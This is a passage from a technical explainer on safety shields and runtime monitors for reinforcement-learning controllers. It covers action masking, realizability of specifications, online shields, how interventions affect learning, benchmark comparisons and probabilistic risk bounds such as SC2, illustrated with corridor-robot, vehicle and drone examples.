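Suppose the corridor robot is 2.2 cm from the obstacle and uses the more permissive rule $\varepsilon v \le d$, which allows speeds from 0 to 10 cm/s, with a centre of 5 cm/s. The mask compresses the whole original range into the allowed one, so it changes a choice of 25 cm/s to 10, 15 to 7.5, and 8 to 5.75, even though 8 was already safe. Because this mapping is part of the policy, the controller's final choice always lies in the allowed set.

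Stolz and colleagues' *distributional mask* is closer to ordinary masking. It sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. With several continuous actions at once, such as a drone's separate thrusts, the resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the program samples from it with a random walk, which takes $N^3$ steps per sample for $N$ action dimensions. Training also requires the gradient of an integral over the allowed set. This is intractable for the shapes the team uses, so they treat the integral as a constant.

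A third method, the *generator mask*, represents the allowed actions as a zonotope, which is the set of points reached by adding direction vectors, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1, to a centre. The network outputs the factors instead of the action, so every output gives an allowed action.

All three methods require the allowed set to be *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Safe actions do not always form such a set. A car with an obstacle directly ahead may be able to pass on the left or the right, but the steering angles in between lead into the obstacle, so a convex mask could allow passing on only one side.

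Continuous states are also a problem, because the backward search needs a finite game. One approach, used in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), is to round states to the points of a grid. The paper also suggests replacing an unsafe continuous action with the nearest safe one, which again corrects the action after the controller has chosen it.

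In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues explain that finding the most permissive shield for a continuous system is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it for every such system. Practical methods therefore work only for simpler systems or block some safe actions.

### Checking that a safe action always exists

Sometimes no shield is possible. Suppose the vehicle cannot reverse, and in front of it there is a truck instead of a wall, which may roll one cell towards it at every step. The truck can hit even a stationary vehicle at $d = 0$, so the first pass adds that state to the dangerous set. Later passes add $d = 1$, then $d = 2$ and so on, until no winning states remain. Designers then have to weaken the specification or give the vehicle another action, such as reversing.

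A specification is *realizable* if the controller has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. For a finite game, the backward search settles this. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend the check to some specifications about unlimited ranges of numbers. In their example, the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step and the controller replies with an integer $y$. There are two rules:

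- if $x < 10$, the next $y$ must be greater than 9;
- if $x \ge 10$, the present $y$ must be at most $x$.

This specification is realizable, since the controller can always choose $y = 10$. The method checks this automatically by sorting the infinitely many values of $x$ according to which combinations of the comparisons $x < 10$, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$ the controller can bring about. This leaves three cases: $x \le 8$, $x = 9$ and $x \ge 10$. The method can then solve an ordinary finite game, which the controller can win exactly when the original specification is realizable.

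The resulting shield corrects outputs after the controller produces them. When the environment's inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the controller's outputs are 6, 5, 13, 16, 11, the shield changes only the last output, from 11 to 10.

A small change to the rules can make a specification unrealizable. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which $x < 2$ requires the next $y$ to be greater than 1, and $x \ge 2$ requires the present $y$ to be less than $x$. If the environment sets $x$ to 1 and then to 2, the controller's second $y$ must be an integer greater than 1 and less than 2, and no such integer exists.

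Their method finds such failures by writing out the specification for a fixed number of steps. For two steps, with $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ as the requirements at each step, a solver looks for a solution to

$$\exists x_0, x_1\ \forall y_0, y_1\ \neg(\varphi_0 \wedge \varphi_1)$$

A solution is a pair of inputs that leads to a rule violation whatever the controller outputs. Here the solver returns 1 and 2, which shows the designer where the conflict lies. If the search finds nothing, the specification may still be unrealizable, because the environment might need more steps to force a violation or have to adapt its moves to the controller's outputs. The method can also search for adaptive strategies of limited length.

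A check that runs only during operation can miss this problem. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare several simple alternatives to a full shield. A list of if-then conditions can reject a bad action but can replace it only with a default action, which may not be available. A general-purpose solver can search for a safe replacement each time, but it cannot guarantee that one will exist at the next step. In the integer example, such a solver would accept any answer to $x = 1$ and then find none for $x = 2$.

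*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines when a shield is realizable for a plant whose transition probabilities are uncertain. A shield is realizable if a controller that has obeyed it up to any moment can go on obeying it, however the plant behaves. This condition covers all future steps, but the paper proves that a one-step check is enough. If every allowed choice leads only to states in which the shield still allows something, then by induction the controller never gets stuck.

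### Tables and computation on the fly

The backward search is fast relative to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous. If the vehicle's road has 100 cells, there are 300 combinations of distance and speed. Two vehicles have 90,000 joint states, and four have 8.1 billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 article, the best current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

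Alshiekh and colleagues' examples were small. Their program took 2 seconds to produce a shield for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid with bombs, and less than a second for the water tank.

Designers can save time by dividing the game up. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into smaller ones that share information, then compute a shield for each in parallel.

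Designers can also save time by settling for a stricter shield. In the integer example, the controller has the fewest options when $x = 9$, so a program can treat every $x$ below 10 as 9 and still determine correctly whether the specification is realizable. But when $x$ is 0, an answer of 2 is greater than $x$ and not greater than 9. No answer can meet both conditions when $x$ is 9, so a shield built with this shortcut would override the 2 even though it is harmless, as the 2024 paper by Rodríguez and colleagues shows.

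All these methods do their main computation *offline*, before the machine starts, and typically store the results in a table. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) avoid the table by analysing only the situations the machine is about to face, while it runs. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a learned controller steers one snake through a network of corridors and only has to decide at junctions. While its snake moves towards a junction, the shield considers every position the other snake could reach in that time and estimates the collision risk of each exit. It then blocks the exits that are much riskier than the safest one. This always leaves the safest exit available, whereas a fixed limit on risk could block them all.

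The online shield always finished in under a second when it looked up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest computation took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds, because the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The team cites an earlier offline shield for a similar game, which looked 10 steps ahead and took about 6 hours to compute. Making the snakes longer hardly affected the online shield's computation time, even though it greatly increases the number of possible game positions.

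A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can miss danger just beyond them. For the vehicle at (2, 1), a shield that looked one step ahead would allow speeding up, because the crash comes on the second step. Faster vehicles need more steps to stop, so their shields have to look further ahead.

An online computation also has no maximum running time. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommends the method for machines that do not have to decide at every step and can safely wait for an answer. The corridor robot has to decide every 0.22 seconds and keeps moving in the meantime, so it needs a check with a known maximum running time, such as the short formula from the previous section. Kim and colleagues also describe the time needed to compute a safe replacement as an open problem for shields in continuous spaces.

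## How does each form of intervention affect learning?

Engineers can switch on a shield or runtime monitor during training so that the controller's early mistakes do no damage. The interventions also change the experience the controller learns from.

### Which action gets the credit

After each step, a reinforcement-learning program records the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and later uses these records to adjust the network. With a shield, the network chooses one of the allowed actions and the plant carries it out, so the recorded reward is for that action.

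With a runtime monitor, the proposed action and the executed action can differ. Take the vehicle from the previous section, two cells from a wall at speed 1. The network proposes speeding up, the monitor holds the speed instead, and the vehicle moves forward one cell and earns a reward of, say, 1. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record such a step:

| What the program stores | Record for this step |
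|---|---|
| the proposed action | "speed up", reward 1 |
| the executed action | "hold speed", reward 1 |
| the proposed action with a penalty | "speed up", reward 1 minus a penalty |
| both | "speed up" with the penalty, and "hold speed" with reward 1 |

Storing the proposed action treats the monitor as part of the plant. The recorded effect of "speed up" in this state is then to hold the speed, so training doesn't discourage the network from proposing it. Storing the executed action describes the physics correctly, but attributes to the network an action it didn't choose. This matters for *on-policy* algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assume that the current network chose the recorded actions. *Off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions regardless of how they were chosen.

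Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the reward to the executed action. They consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the same reward as its replacement. If the controller ranks three actions and all three are unsafe, it can learn about four actions from one step, the three it ranked and the one executed instead. Könighofer and colleagues, in their 2025 article, also advise crediting the executed action, because an override otherwise breaks the link between an action and its reward. Whether this advice works depends on the learning algorithm, as the benchmark results below show.

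Shields require a small change to Q-learning as well. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\ \text{allowed in}\ s'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum over action values has to exclude the forbidden actions. The controller never tries them, so experience never corrects their value estimates, and an estimate that started too high would make the states leading up to that action look better than they are.

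### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge in any Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues extend such proofs to shielded learning by treating the plant and the shield together as a single MDP. This requires that the learner observes the shield's state and that the shield's behaviour does not change over time.

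The water tank shows why the learner needs the shield's state. Suppose the tank is half full and the valve is open. A post-posed shield lets the action "close" take effect only if the valve has been open for three seconds. A learner that saw only the water level and the valve setting would get different results from the same action in what looked like the same state, and the convergence proofs don't cover that. The shield's state removes the ambiguity because it includes how long the valve has had its setting. The vehicle's learner doesn't need this extra input, because the distance and speed already determine which actions are safe.

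The shield may choose a replacement at random, but the probabilities must stay fixed for each combination of plant state, shield state and submitted ranking. If a monitor replaced "speed up" with holding the vehicle's speed in the first half of training and with slowing down in the second, what the learner had learned about "speed up" would become wrong halfway through. The 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues applies the same condition to the restrictions of a preemptive shield. It also describes shields that relax their risk limit as the controller improves, but the convergence argument does not cover training while the limit is still changing.

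*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a runtime monitor need not worsen the policy a learner converges to. The result applies to a "perfect safety filter", a monitor that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action counts as safe if it keeps the plant in the equivalent of a safety game's winning region. A policy that is optimal in training with this filter, and then runs through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

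The filter does not change the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The best filtered policy is therefore at least as good as the best safe one. It can't be better, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy.

The corridor robot's original monitor is not perfect in this sense because it rejects the harmless speed of 10 cm/s at a distance of 5 cm. If the robot started there and earned a reward for getting closer, it would never move, however long it trained. The more permissive rule $\varepsilon v \le d$ would let it move forward slowly.

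Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated three-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In one task the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a walled square. The exact filter requires too much computation for this car, so the team trained neural networks to approximate it. A filter that relied only on a network's output allowed some violations. A second filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs per task.

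With either filter, the car's final return was at least as high as that of the same learning algorithm without one. On the circling task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest this was because the unfiltered learner often hit the wall, which ended the episode. The filter made less difference on the goal task because the direct route was often clear. The theorem doesn't cover the speed of learning.

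### Experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on four tasks. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a set order without hitting walls. On a 9-by-9 grid it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps, and on a 15-by-9 grid it also had to avoid a moving opponent. The robot learned by Q-learning, with a separate estimate for each pair of state and action.

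The shielded robots tended to learn faster, and only the unshielded ones had episodes with negative total reward. On the smaller grid, large penalties for violations kept the unshielded robot from reaching the maximum reward, which it did reach without them. On the larger grid, the only version that found the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Robots that proposed a single action, or that received penalties for corrections, settled on a worse path.

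In the second task, a neural network steered a car clockwise around a block by choosing among eight headings. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. With a shield and no penalties, it never crashed and learned faster. In the third task, the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without rescued divers. This left the learner's performance unchanged. In the fourth task, the water tank, the learners found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

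A shield can speed up learning because the controller trains on behaviour it will be able to use. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded learner converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed, and both reached a similar reward.

A strict shield can also make a controller perform worse. In the team's other demonstration, wind could push the drone into a building. A shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone on a long detour, and the controller's final reward was lower than with shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps. Könighofer and colleagues add that visiting unsafe states can help a learner generalise, and that a shield prevents these visits.

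### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, which is a shield, with replacement and projection, which are runtime monitors, using the same set of safe states for all three. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or a fixed fallback for the proposed action, while projection substitutes the safe action closest to it.

The team trained controllers to balance a pendulum and to hover a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. None of the protected controllers violated the safety specification in either task. The differences between the devices were clearer on the quadrotor, the harder task.

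The table shows the average reward for three of the algorithms in 30 test episodes with the quadrotor after training. Values closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of steps in which the monitor changed the action. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action, and both monitors stored the proposed action during training. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions.

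| Algorithm | No device | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement did best during training, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it over projection. However, projection did best with continuous PPO, and masking did best with TD3. Results also varied a lot between runs. With discrete PPO, for example, the standard deviations for the three interventions were between 0.14 and 0.16. The results come from only two simulated balancing tasks, which are a narrow basis for a general ranking.

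Projection always moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step and may explain some of its results. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the controller may have almost no safe actions left. Small rounding errors can also leave the search for the nearest safe action without a solution, so projection needs a backup. The continuous mask in this benchmark was an early design that could only represent the allowed actions as a box centred in the full range, so it excluded many safe actions that later masks, such as the ray mask, can keep.

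How the program recorded its steps mattered at least as much as the choice of device. These are the quadrotor results for random replacement:

| What the program stored | PPO, discrete | PPO, continuous | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the proposed action | −0.13 (2%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| the executed action | −0.42 (82%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| the proposed action with a penalty | −0.11 (0%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.21 (13%) |
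| both | −0.38 (32%) | −0.36 (41%) | −0.21 (6%) |

Crediting the executed action did not harm TD3 but badly harmed PPO, whose trained controllers needed correction in more than 80% of steps. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the harm to PPO's assumption that its data come from the current policy, and they advise storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. The 2025 recommendation to credit the executed action should therefore be limited to those algorithms. The demonstrations in that article don't test the recommendation, because they used PPO behind preemptive shields, where the chosen and executed actions are always the same.

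The penalty gave the best results on average, even when it was a constant. With projection and discrete PPO, it cut interventions from 46% to 2% of steps and improved reward from −0.34 to −0.24. In the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, however, penalties for corrected actions led to a worse path. In principle, the controller can avoid such a penalty by proposing a safe action itself. But a controller that explores at random near the edge of the safe set will keep being penalized, and may learn to stay further from the edge than it has to.

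### When different proposals have the same effect

More recent work explains why a penalty helps with projection in particular. Suppose the corridor robot is 5 cm from the obstacle and the permissive rule caps its speed at 22.7 cm/s. Without a penalty, projection turns proposals of 23, 24 and 25 cm/s into 22.7, and all three lead to the same reward and next state. If the best speed is 15 cm/s and the network proposes 24, a slightly lower proposal changes nothing, so the network gets no signal to slow down.

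Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. Many algorithms for continuous actions train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return of each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. With aliasing, an accurate critic's estimate does not change beyond the edge of the safe set. With several action dimensions, it stays constant only in the direction perpendicular to the edge, so the policy can still improve along the edge.

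Another design builds the projection into the policy, so that the critic receives only safe actions. The program then has to differentiate through the projection. For the robot, the projection is $\Phi(u) = \min(u, 22.7)$, whose derivative is zero for every $u$ above 22.7, so the signal vanishes in the projection instead. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. For some algorithms with random policies, even the individual training updates are identical. With deterministic policies, the two designs can produce different controllers, and in the team's experiments aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. One reason is that a real critic is never perfectly accurate, and when the projection is outside the policy, the critic's errors can supply a slope where an exact critic would have none.

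The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\lVert u - \Phi(u) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is the proposed action and $w$ sets the strength. With $w = 1$, a proposal of 25 cm/s costs 5.29 and one of 23 cm/s costs 0.09, so the network now has a reason to move towards the safe range. Once its proposals are inside that range, the ordinary reward can guide it to 15. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers trained with a proportional penalty often did better than those with a constant penalty or none. With a suitable remedy, building the projection into the policy can match or beat the other design.

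This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues. The theorem concerns the optimal policy under the filter, and it guarantees convergence with the filter only for algorithms that already converge on every ordinary MDP of the relevant kind. Aliasing can keep a practical algorithm from reaching that policy. Replacing unsafe actions with a single fallback also causes aliasing, because it maps every unsafe proposal to the same action. A mask over discrete actions avoids the problem, because the plant always carries out the action the network chose.

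### Removing the device after training

A controller that trains behind a safety device may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training, whether or not rejected actions are punished. If a rejected action earns the same reward as its replacement, an optimal policy may well propose unsafe actions. Punishing rejected actions discourages them but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

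Markgraf and colleagues show how this can happen. They trained a critic for a single state of a quadrotor, then adjusted a deterministic policy in 50 steps. Without a safety device, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With projection in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action because the critic did not steer it back to the safe set.

The intervention rates in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues indicate how much a trained controller relies on its monitor. They range from 86% of steps for continuous PPO with executed actions to about 0% for discrete PPO with a penalty. Even the discrete PPO controller might fail without its monitor, because 30 test episodes are far too few to reveal rare failures. Neither Krasowski and colleagues nor Alshiekh and colleagues report removing the monitor or shield from a trained controller and counting the violations.

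Dependence on a shield is harder to measure, because there are no rejected proposals to count. In the earlier masking example, the network gave "speed up" a probability of 0.5 two cells from the wall. With the mask, the vehicle never speeds up there, so training includes no bad outcome that would lower that probability. Without the mask, the vehicle might speed up half the time. Krasowski and colleagues suggest studying whether informing the network about the mask during training helps.

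Replacing the monitor after training can also cause trouble. If the vehicle's controller has learned that proposing "speed up" near the wall holds the speed, a new monitor that brakes instead will keep the vehicle safe but make it slower. Adding a monitor only after training has a similar drawback. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which controllers that were unaware of a safety filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the filter's repeated overrides made the machine oscillate. They recommend training and running the controller with the same filter, and making that filter as permissive as possible.

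## Do monitors and shields offer the same safety guarantee?

Monitors and shields give the same safety guarantee if they allow the same actions, although they affect learning differently. The strength of that guarantee depends on how the designer worked out which actions to allow.

### One proof for both devices

Let $\textit{Safe}(s)$ be the set of actions that pass the controller monitor in state $s$. For the corridor robot, it contains every speed from 0 to 25 cm/s at a distance of 6 cm, and only a speed of zero at 5 cm. The proof needs three facts:

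1. The invariant holds at the start, and it implies safety.
2. If the invariant holds when a cycle begins and the executed action is in $\textit{Safe}(s)$, the modelled plant stays safe during the cycle and the invariant holds at the end.
3. Whenever the invariant holds, $\textit{Safe}(s)$ contains at least one action.

With a shield, the controller chooses from $\textit{Safe}(s)$. A runtime monitor executes the proposed action if it is in that set, and otherwise executes a fallback that is also in the set. In both cases the executed action is in the set, so by the second fact the invariant holds after the cycle, and by induction after every later one. The induction doesn't depend on how the action was chosen. Krasowski and colleagues likewise use a single proposition for masking, replacement and projection. They count an action as verified only if every state it can lead to is safe and has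 a verified action of its own.

The third fact is a requirement for monitors as well as shields, because it is equivalent to having a fallback for every state in the invariant. If every such state has a fallback, $\textit{Safe}(s)$ is never empty there, and if $\textit{Safe}(s)$ is never empty, picking one member for each state gives a fallback. Without this condition, both devices can get stuck. In the version of the robot's model that had only the *drive* branch, $\textit{Safe}(s)$ is empty at 5 cm, so a shield would have no action to offer and a monitor would have none to substitute.

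Monitors and shields have different practical demands because only a shield needs the whole set. Krasowski and colleagues note that when computing this set takes too long, a failsafe controller is the only feasible source of replacements.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines conversions between monitors and shields. To turn a monitor into a shield, a designer offers the controller exactly the choices that the monitor would leave unchanged. To turn a shield into a monitor, the designer has the monitor keep any choice the shield allows and replace any other with a safe one.

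A monitor and a shield with the same safety guarantee can still behave differently. Under the permissive rule $\varepsilon v \le d$, a robot 5 cm from the obstacle may drive at up to 22.7 cm/s. If the network would otherwise output 25 cm/s, a monitor whose fallback is to stop will send zero, while a shielded network might output 22.7 cm/s, and neither speed causes a collision.

The proof also assumes that a shielded controller chooses from the set of actions it receives. If a bug lets the network choose an action outside that set, the shield cannot block it, whereas a monitor checks every action the network outputs.

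### Where the allowed set comes from

Either device can use any of the following methods, and the guarantee changes with the method:

| Source of the allowed set | What the guarantee covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| proof in dL | every moment of the modelled motion | unlimited |
| game on a finite model | every step of the model, whatever the environment does | unlimited |
| look-ahead over $h$ steps | violations within the next $h$ steps | limited, unless each look-ahead ends in a state known to stay safe |
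| risk threshold | the estimated risk of each action | depends on how the risks add up |

All four hold only relative to a model, and some methods also rely on estimates made while the machine runs.

A proof in dL covers the motion between decisions because the model includes the differential equation, whereas a finite game covers only what its designer put into each step. Suppose a vehicle moves two cells per step and an obstacle is one cell wide. The designer has to make the game check the cell the vehicle crosses as well as the one where it ends up, or the vehicle can pass through the obstacle without a recorded violation.

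The third fact may not hold if the look-ahead is short. For example, a one-step check would let the earlier vehicle, at speed 1 and two cells from the wall, speed up into a state with no safe action. Krasowski and colleagues describe a remedy that accepts an action only if the machine can follow it with a sequence of actions ending in a *safe terminal set*, a set of states in which it can remain safe.

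For the vehicle, standing still can serve as the terminal set. A check that looks two steps ahead and requires the vehicle to be able to stop by then will reject speeding up two cells from the wall. It will accept holding the speed, because the vehicle can stop on the following step. This check guarantees safety indefinitely, since a stopped vehicle can stay stopped. But it is stricter than necessary, because it also rejects speeding up three cells from the wall, where the vehicle could still stop safely but would need a third step.

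Krasowski and colleagues explain that when no strategy can rule out a collision, as with the truck in the earlier example, designers often settle for *legal* or *passive* safety, which does not count unavoidable violations caused by others. A vehicle with either guarantee may still be in a collision.

### Probabilistic shields

Absolute safety may be impossible or come only with major drawbacks. In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a sensor that rarely fails. Modeling the sensor as never failing is too optimistic, but if the model allows a failure at every step, the controller may be left with no useful action. A *probabilistic shield* uses the probability of failure instead.

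Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed the method for the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse. They observed how the ghosts or the other forklifts moved in small layouts and turned the frequencies into probabilities. For each action $a$ in state $s$, a program then computed a risk value:

$$\textit{risk}(s,a) = \text{the lowest achievable probability of a violation after } a$$

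"Lowest achievable" means that the controller acts as safely as possible from then on.

An *absolute threshold* blocks every action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. A *relative threshold* compares each action with the safest one available. Jansen and colleagues' version allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot \textit{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{b}\,\textit{risk}(s,b)$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and at $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. Here is how the two thresholds treat three possible exits from a junction:

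| Risks of the three exits | Absolute limit of 5% | Relative threshold, $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 3%, 10% | allows the first two | allows the first two |
| 20%, 30%, 90% | allows none | allows the first two |
| 0%, 0.1%, 10% | allows the first two | allows only the first |

In a dangerous state, even the actions that pass the relative threshold may be dangerous. When a risk-free action exists, the threshold blocks every action that carries even a small risk.

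Jansen and colleagues computed risks over the next 10 steps. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the controller does, and errors in the learned probabilities accumulate. In the smallest Pac-Man maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the controller never won with or without the shield, but it scored higher with the shield. Several ghosts can surround Pac-Man, and a 10-step look-ahead detects this too late.

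### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that a machine has a 0.1% risk of failure at each step and that the steps are independent. The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. The corridor robot completes 1,000 control cycles in less than four minutes. To keep the risk over those cycles at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%, and a longer run would need a still lower one. If failures tended to cluster in the same runs, fewer runs would contain one, but a limit on each step does not ensure that.

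The risk values in a probabilistic shield are also a problem because they assume safe behaviour later on. Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 article illustrates this with a four-step run. At each step, action $A$ is safe and action $B$ has a 10% chance of causing a violation. The designer wants the risk of the whole run to be at most 10%.

The risk value of $B$ is 10% at every step, since the controller could choose $A$ from then on, so the shield allows $B$ each time. A controller that always chooses $B$ has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. The 3% and 5% thresholds in the drone demonstration also applied to the risk value at each step, so they did not cap the total risk of a delivery at those levels.

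Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. They mention a stricter risk value that assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. An absolute limit on this value would bound the risk of the run, but it can block every action. In the four-step example, even $A$ would have a value of 27% at the first step, because the controller might choose $B$ three times afterwards. The shield would then block every action, although choosing $A$ throughout is completely safe.

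Heck and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a machine reaches a left or a right junction, each with probability 50%. At both junctions it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes a crash, and the overall probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A controller that crashes only at the left junction meets this limit, as does one that crashes only at the right, but one that crashes at whichever junction it reaches exceeds it.

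When the controller proposes the crash at the left junction, a monitor cannot determine what the controller would have done at the right junction. If the monitor allows the crash at both junctions, the total risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the crash at one of them, it interferes with a controller that met the limit. A shield has the same problem, and a similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, which is why the game-based shields could guarantee safety without blocking more than necessary.

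A device can still guarantee the overall limit if it fixes in advance where to allow risk. Heck and colleagues' *online shield* begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices it blocked and adds those that keep the worst-case risk of the whole run within the limit. It has to wait until the episode ends because a shield that updated itself at the junction would allow the crash on the left in runs that go left and the crash on the right in runs that go right, for a total risk of 100%.

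Their experiments include a simulated power-management task with a controller that ignores safety. These are the results for an overall limit of 5%:

| Device | Probability of a violation | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.9% | 100% |
| absolute-safety shield | 0% | 77.1% |
| shield with a threshold on each step | 47.9% | 100% |
| online shield | 4.7% | 83.9% |

The threshold in this task was a fixed margin above the lowest risk, and it blocked nothing. In another task, a grid with slippery cells and a pit, the same kind of shield blocked too much. With a 10% limit, it allowed only 2% of the controller's choices, compared with 20% for the online shield.

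### Tracking the remaining risk in SC2

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, bound the risk of the whole run by adding a number to the state. This number, here called the target $q$, is the minimum probability with which the machine must stay safe from now on. At each step the controller chooses a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action and a new target $q'(a,s')$ for each state $s'$ that might follow. For a simple requirement to avoid unsafe states, these choices must satisfy

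$$q \le \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(a,s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to $s'$. The right side is the average of the new targets. An unsafe state counts as zero, and every other target must be achievable from its state.

In the four-step example, the initial target is 0.9. If the controller first chooses $B$ with probability 1, it survives that step with probability 0.9, so the next target must be 1. It then has to choose $A$ for the rest of the run. If it starts with $A$, it can keep the target at 0.9 and use $B$ later.

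With an initial target of 0.95, the controller may choose $B$ with probability at most 0.5, and only if it chooses $A$ from then on. A mask that either allows or blocks $B$ could not express this limit, so SC2 restricts the action probabilities instead.

The proof is again by induction on the number of steps. Over zero steps, the machine stays safe with probability 1, which meets any target. If every target holds for the next $n$ steps, the inequality implies that the current target holds for $n+1$ steps. The initial target therefore holds for any number of steps, and so for an unlimited run.

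Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this covers training as well as the finished controller, and that the restriction still allows the best safe policy. Their result does not conflict with Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the controller now sets its targets in advance. Before it reaches either junction, it can set a target of 0 for the left and 1 for the right, or the reverse.

In SC2's implementation, a network outputs action probabilities and targets. If they violate the inequality, the program mixes them with a pair known to satisfy it. This step works like a runtime monitor because it corrects the network's output, even though SC2 is called a shield.

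The team tested SC2 on four simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states in its safety model. The machine had to stay forever in states from which it had at least a 60% chance of never reaching an unsafe state. One version of the requirement called for it to do this with probability at least 50%, and the other with probability at least 90%. A designer might want a human to take over in states where the chance of staying safe is below 60%. The experiments measured only reward, so the evidence that SC2 meets the requirement comes from the proof.

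SC2 needs the plant's transition probabilities, and it cannot guarantee safety over unlimited time for every plant. If every action carries at least a 0.1% risk of failure at every step, the plant will eventually fail with probability 1, so no target above zero for the probability of staying safe is achievable. For such plants, Könighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery. They also note that tracking past risks leaves a controller with fewer options after it has taken a risk and survived, even if it is no longer in danger.

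### Safety without progress

A safety guarantee, whether from a monitor or a shield, does not ensure that the machine completes its task. For example, the rule $\textit{Safe}(s) = \{0\}$, which makes the robot always stop, satisfies all three facts in the proof at the start of this section, but the robot never delivers anything.

"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Könighofer and colleagues explain in the 2025 article that a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. If the drone has to arrive within 30 minutes, a recording of the first 30 minutes is enough to show a violation. A designer can therefore add a clock to the safety game and have the shield enforce the deadline, which means the shield can no longer always allow the drone to hover in place. But the clock adds states to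 the game, and if wind can delay the drone indefinitely, no shield can meet the specification.

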